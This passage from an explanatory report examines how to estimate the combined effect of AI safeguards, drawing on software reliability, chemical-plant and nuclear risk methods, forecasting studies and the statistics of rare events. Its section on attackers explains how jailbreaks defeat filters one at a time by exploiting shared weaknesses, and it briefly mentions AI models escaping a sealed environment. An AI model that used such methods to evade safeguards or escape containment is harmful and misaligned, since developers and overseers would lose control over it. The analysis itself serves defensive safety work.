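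Clymer and colleagues aim for an upper bound by making conservative choices throughout. They still call their uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution when a safety case is sensitive to its details. They think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. This seems right if the developer publishes the inputs with the result.

Conservative choices multiply just as errors do. A developer that doubles each of four inputs to be safe gets a risk estimate 16 times its best guess, and may hold back a system that was well below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations like this would be "crying wolf" and would burden companies unnecessarily. They leave open how to make the estimates reliable without being so conservative. In the meantime, a developer could report its best guess next to the conservative figure, so readers can see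 how much of the estimated risk comes from caution.

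## When the effects of several safeguards can be multiplied

AI developers usually put more than one safeguard between an attacker and a harmful answer. One filter may screen the request, the model may refuse, and another filter may screen the model's output. Suppose a developer tests two filters separately and finds that each misses 10% of dangerous attempts, which is a reduction factor of 10. Together they miss 1%, a reduction factor of 100, only if the second filter also misses 10% of the attempts that get past the first.

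The correct calculation is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The last probability equals 10% only if the second filter does as well on attempts that get past the first filter as on attempts in general. Statisticians call this independence. Independence is doubtful here because an attempt that got past one filter is probably harder to catch than most.

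Multiplying is also tempting because it would greatly reduce the testing needed. According to *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a system must pass about 4,600 tests in a row to give 99% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 46,000 for a rate below 1 in 10,000. By the same formula, a rate below 1 in 100 takes only about 460. A developer allowed to multiply could therefore test two filters to 1 in 100 each and claim 1 in 10,000 for the pair after fewer than 1,000 tests in total.

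### Why separately built safeguards fail together

Researchers studied this problem in ordinary software in the 1980s. Engineers working on aircraft controls and reactor shutdown systems had begun asking separate teams to write the same program, hoping that the teams would make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that such programs should be expected to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when the teams never communicate.

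Their argument carries over to safeguards. Let θ(x) be the chance that a safeguard misses a particular attempt x, taken over all the safeguards that developers might have built for the job. This is the difficulty of the attempt. If two teams work separately, both of their safeguards miss x with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows which attempts will arrive, so the joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all of them:

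P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the miss rate of a single safeguard. The last step holds because variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average. The first term on the right is the product of the two safeguards' miss rates, and the second is the variance in difficulty between attempts. Variance can't be negative, so multiplying the miss rates never overstates the chance that both safeguards miss an attempt, and it is exactly right only if all attempts are equally difficult.

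In each of these examples, a single safeguard misses 10% of attempts:

| How difficulty varies | Both miss | Factor gained from the second safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 10% chance of getting past | 1% | 10 |
| Half of attempts have a 1% chance, half have 19% | 1.81% | 5.5 |
| One attempt in ten always gets past, the rest never do | 10% | 1 (no gain) |

In the middle row, the joint rate is ½ × 0.01² + ½ × 0.19² = 0.0181. An attempt that has beaten the first safeguard has an 18.1% chance of beating the second, because it probably came from the difficult half. In the last row, the second safeguard stops only attempts that the first already stops.

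A low failure rate doesn't make independence more plausible. In an example by Littlewood and his co-authors, 99% of the situations a program meets are so easy that no version fails on them. A single version fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together 0.0034% of the time. They actually fail together 0.37% of the time, more than 100 times as often, because all the failures occur in the remaining 1% of situations.

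Eckhardt and Lee mainly studied systems in which several programs vote and the majority wins. For a pattern of difficulty they considered realistic, using five programs reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas assuming independence would have given a factor of more than 100,000. They also found that adding voters can make a system worse if there are inputs on which most programs are wrong. An AI developer that relies on a majority vote among several monitors could have the same problem. But if any one monitor can block a request, adding a monitor can't increase the number of misses.

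Nobody can measure θ for a new project, because that would take many separately built safeguards for the same job, and a developer has only the few it built. The formula also describes only the average pair of safeguards, and a particular pair may overlap more or less. A developer can conclude from the formula that independence is a bad default, but can't use it to work out how far its own safeguards are from independence.

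### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experimental test. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed from program to program so that they would not filter out the mistakes the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of an extra program that had already been through several million tests.

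Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 of the million cases. Instead, more than one failed on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all 323 of those cases. The Irvine program failed 936 times in total, so if the failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same case. A system that needed only one of these two programs to be right would have been no more reliable than the Virginia program alone, as in the last row of the table above.

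Although the students had not copied each other, several had misunderstood the same mathematics. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may be part of the reason, since it could tend to catch the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the common ones.

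The experiment covered one small task, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. They did not conclude that redundancy is useless, and their data suggest that it helps. According to Littlewood and colleagues, voting systems made from three of the 27 programs were on average ten times more reliable than single programs, although some were less reliable than some single programs. In a different experiment, a second version of a program masked about 70% of the first version's failures, reducing them by a factor of a little over 3.

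### Making the safeguards different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams find the same things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If a manager makes two teams use different methods, each method has its own difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint miss rate becomes:

P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

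The covariance is positive if the two safeguards tend to miss the same attempts, and negative if each tends to catch the attempts the other misses. For example, suppose that in the middle row of the table, the half of attempts that are hard for safeguard A are easy for B, and the other half are easy for A and hard for B. Each still misses 10% overall, but on any given attempt one has a 1% chance of missing and the other has a 19% chance. Both therefore miss only 0.19% of the time, about a fifth of the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

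So in theory, deliberate diversity can do better than independence, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this for a real system. The one negative correlation they mention comes from what they call a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. They think it is realistic to expect a positive correlation, but a smaller one than if both teams had used the same method.

Diversity can also make a pair of safeguards less reliable. If method B is very different from A but much less reliable, a pair with one safeguard built by each method may miss more than a pair built with A alone. Littlewood and Miller proved that when the methods are equally good, it is best to spread the safeguards across them as evenly as possible. With five safeguards and three methods, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. The proof applies to systems where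 one safeguard's success is enough, not to majority voting.

### How chemical plants limit the multiplication

Chemical engineers routinely multiply the effects of safeguards, under rules meant to keep them from overstating how much the risk is reduced. Their usual method is layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which several companies developed in the 1990s. The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often the event that starts it happens, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails when needed. If a compressor fails once in 10 years, and the two layers that should prevent an accident fail 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100, the accident should happen about once in 10,000 years. The estimate is meant to be accurate only to within about a factor of 10.

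Purdue University teaches that a safeguard must meet four conditions to count as a layer. It must be designed for the specific hazard, be independent of the initial failure and of the other layers, reduce risk by at least a factor of 10, and be auditable. Training and routine maintenance don't count as layers.

*Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes how plants get around the independence condition, sometimes unintentionally. (Bridges and Dowell led the writing of the first LOPA textbook.) A plant might have two sensors and two shut-off valves, all connected to one safety computer. Some analysts split this equipment into two systems, each with one sensor and one valve, and multiply their failure probabilities. This gives a lower estimate of risk, but it leaves out the computer, whose failure would disable both systems. Safeguards can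 also share people, so Bridges and colleagues allow an analyst to count any one work group, such as an operating shift, only once in a scenario. If the layers are not independent, they say, the analyst can't use LOPA at all and must model the connections explicitly.

Other rules limit how much credit layers can get. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* discusses a rule that caps the credit for a plant's ordinary control system at a reduction factor of 10, however well the system seems to work. Primatech, a consultancy, advises that if one cause could disable several layers, the analyst should count only one of them, choosing the least reliable to be conservative.

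A less drastic approach is to assume that some fraction of each layer's failures comes from causes that affect both layers. Engineers call this fraction β. Suppose each layer fails 1% of the time and β is 10%. The layers then fail together at least 0.1% of the time from shared causes and about 0.01% of the time by coincidence, for a total roughly 11 times what independence predicts. Because most of that total comes from shared causes, improving either layer won't help much unless the improvement also removes some of those causes.

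The failure probability assigned to each layer is often wrong too. Bridges and colleagues complain that analysts copy numbers from a handbook without checking that they hold at the plant. For example, companies that studied their own plants found that relief valves, which release pressure before a vessel bursts, failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But between 1% and 4% of the time, somebody had left a separate valve on the same pipe closed, despite a tag certifying that it was sealed open. The committee writing the industry's guidelines therefore set the failure probability for this arrangement at 10%, until independent audits show that this mistake happens less than 0.5% of the time at the plant, or the plant installs something more reliable.

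Plants also have to keep testing, because a safety device can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a valve breaks about once in 50 years and engineers test it once a year. Each time, it stays broken for six months on average, so it is out of action about 1% of the time. If they tested it only every ten years, it would be out of action nearly 10% of the time. Bridges and colleagues want plants to record the results and to treat every layer found broken as a near miss. They also want plants to test how people respond to critical alarms, which most of the companies they deal with don't do.

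Even simple cases can go wrong. After the fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the authorities wanted the systems that stop a tank from overfilling to be physically and electrically separate from the gauges that measure its level. Regulators reviewed a sample of the assessments that followed and found fundamental errors, according to UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators.

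### Attackers and shared models

Estimating the combined effect of safeguards is harder when someone is trying to defeat them. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random from a fixed mix, but an attacker chooses the inputs and will send more of whatever works. In the middle row of the table, an attacker who works out which attempts are difficult will send only those. Each filter then misses 19% of the attempts, and 3.61% get past both, twice the rate the developer measured. In the last row, an attacker who finds the right kind of attempt gets through every time.

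A universal jailbreak comes close to this last case. The one from Anthropic's public demonstration got past the input filter, the model's own refusals and the output filter. Finding such a jailbreak is easier if attackers can tell which safeguard blocked them, because they can then work on the safeguards one at a time.

AI safeguards are also likely to have more in common than the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A developer may build its input and output filters from the same base model and train both on the same collection of attacks. Both filters may then be weak against any kind of request that the collection leaves out, and so may the assistant if the developer built it from the same base model. Red-teaming could increase the overlap, because the developer fixes the weaknesses that testers find, and the weaknesses that remain in every layer are the ones their methods tend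 to miss. Hiring a second red team helps less if it uses the same methods. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, concludes that the benefit of combining ways to find faults is affected by the dependence between them as well as by how good each one is.

A single flaw can also disable safeguards with unrelated designs. If the software that routes requests to two very different filters fails to send some requests to either one, neither filter can catch them. The escape of OpenAI's models from a sealed environment in July 2026 is a related case, since any other protection that relied on the models staying inside would have failed at the same time.

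Still, two imperfect filters can be much better than one. Even with the overlap in the middle row of the table, the second filter cuts misses by a factor of 5.5. The best safeguards to add are those that work on different principles from the existing ones. A filter that reads the text of a request and a check on who is making it probably have different weaknesses, while two text filters from the same base model may not. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that even safeguards that work on different principles may not be independent, because their designers can make similar mistakes, so the developer still has to measure the overlap.

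### Testing the layers together

The developer can measure the joint miss rate by sending the same attempts through both filters and recording each filter's result, even when the first filter blocks an attempt. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts get past the first filter, and 18 of those also get past the second. The joint miss rate is then 1.8%, calculated without assuming that the filters fail independently. The most important figure is the second filter's 18% miss rate on attempts that got past the first. It is also the least certain because it rests on only 100 attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 27%.

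These figures describe only the attempts in the test, so the developer also needs testers who attack the complete system and adapt to it. The red team in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues does this. The delay that team measures already includes most of the overlap between safeguards, so the developer doesn't need to multiply separate estimates. The exception is the time added for account bans. If the same trick helps an attacker get past both the bans and the filters, the estimated total delay will be too long.

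An AI developer could also borrow some of the chemical engineers' rules. It could count all the filters built from one base model as a single layer, unless joint tests justify counting them as more than one. It could regularly send known dangerous requests through the live service to check that the filters are running, much as a plant tests its valves every year. And it could include in each layer's failure rate the share of traffic that never reaches the filter, such as traffic from exempt customers.

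## How estimates are validated and how they have compared with results

A risk model always produces a number, whether or not the number is any good. Anyone who wants to know how far to trust it can do four things:

1. Check where the inputs came from. Somebody may have measured a pump's failure rate or a filter's block rate, or an expert may have guessed it.
2. Ask independent teams to estimate the same risk, and compare their answers.
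3. Wait to see whether the model's forecasts come true.
4. Look for routes to harm that the model leaves out.

A model can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. Engineers at a nuclear plant may have decades of data on pump failures but use it in a model that leaves out tsunamis. Teams that learned from the same textbook may agree closely on a wrong number. Comparing forecasts with events is the most decisive check for common harms, but it rarely works for the catastrophes that many AI safety cases are about.

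### Why rare events can't confirm an estimate

Suppose a developer claims that its system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing a disaster. If the yearly rate is λ, the chance of seeing no disaster in T years is e^(−λT). To rule out rates above 1 in 10 million with 95% confidence, e^(−λT) must be at most 5% when λ is 1 in 10 million, so the system has to run for about 3/λ, or 30 million, years without a disaster. Pooling data from many systems shortens this time, but only if the systems are alike.

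A disaster in the first year would count heavily against the claim. Accidents can refute a very low estimate, but their absence does almost nothing to confirm it. If an estimate is less extreme, even an accident may be only weak evidence against it. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), compare this to rolling two dice. A correct model gives a total of 12 a chance of 1 in 36, so rolling a 12 does not show that the model is wrong. They say engineers learn more after an accident by comparing its causes with the causes in the model.

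Engineers can also test parts of a model when they can't test the whole, because components such as pumps and generators fail often enough to count. Siu and colleagues mention a set of NRC studies that compared the predicted reliability of five types of safety system with their actual performance. Predictions were reasonably consistent with performance for four types, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. They also note that experts' early guesses about how often accidents would begin turned out to be too high once there were statistics. But a model with accurate parts can still combine them wrongly or leave something out.

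### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams assessed the risk of the same chemical plant for an EU project called ASSURANCE. The teams came from consultancies, universities, research institutes and the British safety regulator. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the results. The plant stored ammonia for a fertilizer factory in a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank and ten smaller pressurized tanks, and ships and trucks unloaded there. The teams worked from the same documents, had a chance to visit the site, and saw the answers to each other's questions.

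Each team then analyzed a shared list of accidents. Six of the seven calculated probabilities, and their estimates varied enormously:

| Accident | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio | Distance at which the gas could kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 480 years | 14,000 | 200 to 680 m |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | Once in 77,000 years | Once in 125 years | 615 | 118 to 2,300 m |
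| Ship's tank ruptures | Once in 4.3 million years | Once in 17,500 years | 248 | 65 to 10,000 m |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | Once in 100 million years | Once in a million years | 100 | 250 to 4,755 m |
| Pressurized tank ruptures | Once in 2.5 million years | Once in 77,000 years | 33 | 570 to 3,800 m |

Nobody knows the true rates, so we can't tell from the exercise which team was closest. But whatever the true rate is for the truck's unloading arm, at least one team was wrong by a factor of more than 100. The teams agreed most closely about frequency for the pressurized tanks, but a town planner would still have to keep houses 570 meters away according to one team and 3,800 meters away according to another.

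Many of the causes were mundane. One team counted 10 meters of a pipeline and another counted 1,000. Some teams assumed that equipment was in use all year, and others only part of the time. Two teams took the failure rate of the refrigerated tank from the same source but chose figures that differed by a factor of 50. Lauridsen and colleagues call this "operational" uncertainty, meaning it comes from the analysts' choices and habits, not only from gaps in scientific knowledge.

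A company that hires only one team cannot see how much estimates vary between teams. An earlier European exercise found that the error ranges teams gave for their own estimates were much narrower than the spread between teams. The range from a single team's simulation is therefore probably too narrow, however many random draws it uses.

The teams agreed much better on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six that calculated probabilities ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident, and they nearly agreed on the most likely ones. The seventh team instead counted how many barriers would have to fail before each accident, without considering how good each barrier was, and ranked the same rupture among the most likely. So the six teams may have agreed on the ranking partly because they shared a general approach.

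The teams also agreed on the decision. For an accident expected once in 100,000 years, their estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. Their limit was 10, so every team found the plant unacceptable. (The researchers had invented a dense population nearby to bring out differences between the teams, so the result doesn't show that the real plant was unacceptable.) A hundredfold disagreement doesn't affect the decision if all the estimates are on the same side of the limit, but it would matter a great deal to an AI developer whose risk threshold fell within the range.

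### The dispute over nuclear accident rates

Nuclear engineers have argued for decades about whether their risk models match experience. The dispute is about core damage frequency, or how often per year of operation a reactor is expected to suffer serious damage to its fuel. Engineers calculate it by listing the events that could start an accident and working out how often the safety systems would then fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned the first comprehensive study of this kind, published in 1975. Three years later, after a critical review, the NRC announced that it did not regard the study's estimates of overall risk as reliable, but regulators still came to use the method widely.

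Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared such estimates with the record. By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and he counted eight that had suffered core damage, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. The companies offering new reactors to India claimed rates between 1 in 10 million and about 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year. At those rates, the expected number of accidents over the whole record would have been between 0.0015 and 0.011.

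Raju then calculated how probable the lowest claimed accident rate is, given the accident record. He started by treating all accident rates as equally plausible, then used Bayes' theorem to update on the accidents. Even with assumptions that favored the industry, he found a probability of only about 4 in a trillion trillion that the true rate was 1 in 10 million or lower. He says that the exact figure depends on his simplified model, but that the conclusion still holds if reactors have become exponentially safer over time or if safety varies a lot between regions.

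Siu and colleagues object to this kind of comparison because it treats all reactors as interchangeable. Reactors differ in design and location, and operators have improved them after accidents and after earlier risk studies. The number of accidents is also disputable. Published estimates based on world experience use from 3 to 11, depending on which reactors they include, how severe an accident must be to count, and whether the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one.

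A fairer comparison would use similar reactors for the estimates and the accident record. Recent estimates of core damage frequency for operating US plants have a median of about 1 in 20,000 per year. US reactors have had one core damage accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If 1 in 20,000 had been the right rate throughout, the chance of at least one accident in that time would have been about 17%, so the record is consistent with that rate. It is also consistent with rates more than ten times higher. US plants would have to run for about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that they meet the NRC's goal of less than 1 in 10,000 per year.

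So we can't tell from the record whether the estimates for US plants are right, but it does show that the manufacturers' figures are wrong for the reactors that have already run. Those figures are for new designs, though, and can be right only if these are roughly 700 to 5,000 times safer than the historical average. Improvements since the 1970s could explain some of that gap, but nobody has run the new designs for long enough to show that the improvements explain all of it. Siu and colleagues accept that modelers should re-examine their methods when their models differ greatly from world experience.

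Fukushima also shows the danger of leaving accident pathways out of a risk estimate. The site had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them. Raju points out that if each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were assumed to be independent, this would be expected about once in 100 billion years. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, risk assessments at Japanese plants had covered only accidents that began inside the plant, so better data on the generators would not have helped. Published American ranges for core damage frequency have a related gap, because they usually reflect uncertainty about the inputs but not about missing scenarios.

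Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) conclude in *Fixing the cracks in the crystal ball* that there is not enough evidence that quantitative risk assessment in general is fit for purpose, although safety engineers use it widely. Its defenders tend to blame bad results on poorly done or misused assessments. Rae and colleagues answer that this defense helps only if people can reliably identify the flaws in a particular assessment, and they propose a scheme meant to cover every potential flaw described in the literature. This requirement seems reasonable, because without it defenders can explain away any failure afterwards.

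Many AI risk estimates would fail at an early stage of validation. Touzet and colleagues find that public estimates mostly measure what AI models can do, and that public scenarios seldom cover the whole chain from hazard to harm.

### Forecasts of biological risk and a laboratory trial

Estimates of catastrophic AI risk depend mostly on expert judgement, so it matters how well experts predict. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reach several levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The institute also asked how safeguards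 would change the risk. In such estimates, experts supply the risk both before and after the safeguard, so no part of the reduction factor is measured.

It will take a long time to find out which figure was closer. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%. The record would favor the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after about 250 years without an epidemic.

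A laboratory experiment tested a related set of forecasts more quickly. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 novices and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The trial therefore came close to measuring a novice's chance of success without an AI assistant and with one that lacks safeguards, two inputs that Clymer and colleagues leave to experts to estimate.

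Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three of the most important tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report their median forecasts. (Superforecasters are people with a track record of accurate predictions.)

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
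|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, but the groups were small and chance could explain the differences between them. Almost everyone expected AI to help, but the trial found no statistically significant effect.

The trial is stronger evidence about how often novices succeed than about how much AI helps them. The percentages correspond to 5 successes among 76 people and 4 among 77. If the true success rate with AI were 27%, we would expect about 21 successes, so that forecast was clearly too high. But with only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups is roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have made novices much less likely to succeed or nearly tripled their chances. The median forecasts implied that AI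 would slightly more than double their chances, which the trial can't rule out.

The trial also can't establish an upper limit on how much later AI systems could help novices. A developer that cited it in a safety case for a 2026 model would have to show that its model helps novices no more than the 2025 models did, which is what the safety case was supposed to establish. Active Site supplied the laboratory materials, so the trial did not test whether novices could have obtained them. It also did not test trained biologists or projects longer than eight weeks.

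After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These new forecasts may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that AI benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. Forecasters have underestimated AI on written tests and overestimated its usefulness in the laboratory, so a developer can't correct for their errors by adjusting every forecast in the same direction.

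The forecasters also estimated the risk that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the results and 0.2% afterwards. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They therefore expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to only about double the risk of an outbreak. No trial has tested how laboratory success affects that risk.

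At first, the middle half of the individual forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They may have learned from the evidence or simply moved toward the group, and the narrower range doesn't show which.

### How confident to be in the whole argument

A safety case combines many claims, and small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) try to calculate the size of that doubt. They apply a method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

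A claim is separate from the confidence that people should have in it. If a weather forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny, and past forecasts of sun were wrong 1 time in 20, listeners can be about 95% confident in this one. A safety claim can also contain a probability, such as a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster, and people can be more or less confident that the argument for it is sound.

To assess confidence in a safety case, the developer first checks that the conclusion follows from the supporting claims. With help from outside critics, it then looks for "defeaters", which are specific reasons why part of the argument might be wrong. The developer also assigns each basic claim a probability of being true and combines these probabilities in one of two ways. It can multiply them, which is correct if the claims are independent. Or it can add up the probabilities that each claim is false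 and subtract the total from 100%, which gives a minimum that holds even if the claims are connected.

Barrett and colleagues tried both on a seven-part fragment of a safety case. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in every part, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be only 65% to 70%. They think 99.3% would be very hard to reach for claims that involve judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts. Several different arguments for the same claim could help, but presumably only to the extent that they don't share a weakness.

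Barrett and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities for the basic claims with the Delphi method, a form of expert elicitation, using language models as the experts. Language models also filled this role for most of SaferAI's cyber scenarios. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect, but repeated estimates can all be wrong, and language models trained on similar text may agree for that reason alone. The weather forecaster's 95% comes from a long record of forecasts that people could check the next day, but AI safety cases have no such record.

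Even 95% confidence in a safety case is too little for a claim about catastrophe. Suppose a safety case puts the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million, but there is a 5% chance that its argument is wrong, in which case the true figure might be 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the figure in the safety case. Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether the confidence needed for the most serious harms is achievable in practice. They still recommend estimating confidence, because looking for doubts improves the safety case even if the final percentage is not credible.

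### When comparisons are sounder than totals

Defenders of risk models often reply that a model can compare options well even if its absolute numbers are wrong. The ammonia teams' agreement on ranking gives this some support. Siu and colleagues make the same point about changes to a nuclear plant. Engineers run the same model with and without the change and subtract one result from the other, which cancels many of the model's errors.

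Which errors cancel depends on whether the developer reports a difference or a ratio. Suppose a model says that a safeguard cuts risk from 10 units to 1:

| What is wrong with the model | True risk before and after | True reduction factor | True absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 and 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Every result is five times too high | 2 and 0.2 | 10 | 1.8 |
| It omits a route to harm worth 9 units, which the safeguard doesn't affect | 19 and 10 | 1.9 | 9 |
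| It overrates the safeguard | 10 and 4 | 2.5 | 6 |

Errors that scale every result, such as a wrong number of attackers, cancel out of the reduction factor, as they did in the uplift model. Omitting a pathway leaves the absolute reduction correct but can make the reduction factor far too high. This is a problem because AI developers usually report factors. If the model overestimates how well the safeguard works, both figures are wrong.

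A model is more reliable for ranking two safeguards than for estimating total risk. A route to harm that the model omits adds the same amount of risk under either safeguard, so the ranking stays the same unless one of them would have blocked that route. But a ranking doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. When the NRC judges a proposed change to a plant, it considers both the plant's estimated core damage frequency and how much the proposal would alter it.

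## What direct observation can establish

A developer that doesn't want to rely on a risk model can count harmful events directly. How much it learns depends on how many it would expect to see. A count can establish within a few years whether the risk of a common harm, such as car crashes, has fallen, but when a harm is rare, seeing no events proves very little because few were expected anyway.

### The rule of three

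Say a safeguard faces n independent attempts and stops every one. If each attempt really had a chance p of getting through, the chance of this clean record would be (1 − p)^n. We can rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value we can't rule out solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

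p ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 such attempts would succeed, by what statisticians call the rule of three. If real attackers make a million such attempts a year, up to 300 could still succeed.

The rule fails if the attempts aren't independent. Ten thousand prompts written from 50 templates may provide little more information than 50 independent prompts, for which the bound is about 6%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by treating the chance that one failure follows another as a separate unknown.

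The same arithmetic applies to a claim of risk reduction. Suppose we would expect m harmful events over some period without a safeguard, and none occur with it. If the safeguard did nothing, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−m), which falls to 5% only when m reaches about 3. A harm expected once a century would therefore have to stay away for 300 years before its absence was statistically significant evidence that the safeguard had reduced the risk at all. Showing a large reduction takes longer still:

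| What a record of zero events would support | Events expected without the safeguard | Years needed if the harm is expected once a year | Years needed if it is expected once a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some reduction | 3 | 3 | 300 |
| At least a twofold reduction | 6 | 6 | 600 |
| At least a tenfold reduction | 30 | 30 | 3,000 |

These figures apply only when the developer knows the baseline exactly. If it has only its own count from an equally long period before the safeguard, it needs at least five events in that period and none afterwards to show a reduction. If the event rate had not changed, each of the five events would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of all five falling in the earlier one would have been only about 3%.

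### Software that should almost never fail

Aviation engineers encountered this limit decades ago, as manufacturers put software in charge of more and more critical systems. The usual requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Two papers from 1993 set out what it would take to show by testing that software is this reliable.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. One failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

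Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs. For one program, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each fix improves the program less than the one before.

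Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a period without failures. They used Bayes' theorem and assumed that the observer knew nothing about the system beforehand. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a 1 in a million chance of running another billion. For a 50% chance of another billion hours without a failure, the observer would already need to have seen a billion.

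Extremely reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. But engineers knew this from the records of a great many switches in service, and had no comparable evidence when they installed the first one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineers behind IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, accept that testing can hardly ever demonstrate such reliability.

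### Adding what is already known

An observer usually knows something about the system beforehand, such as how carefully the developer built it or how well earlier versions worked. Bayes' theorem can combine this prior belief with a record of operation without failures, but the full calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify all of those.

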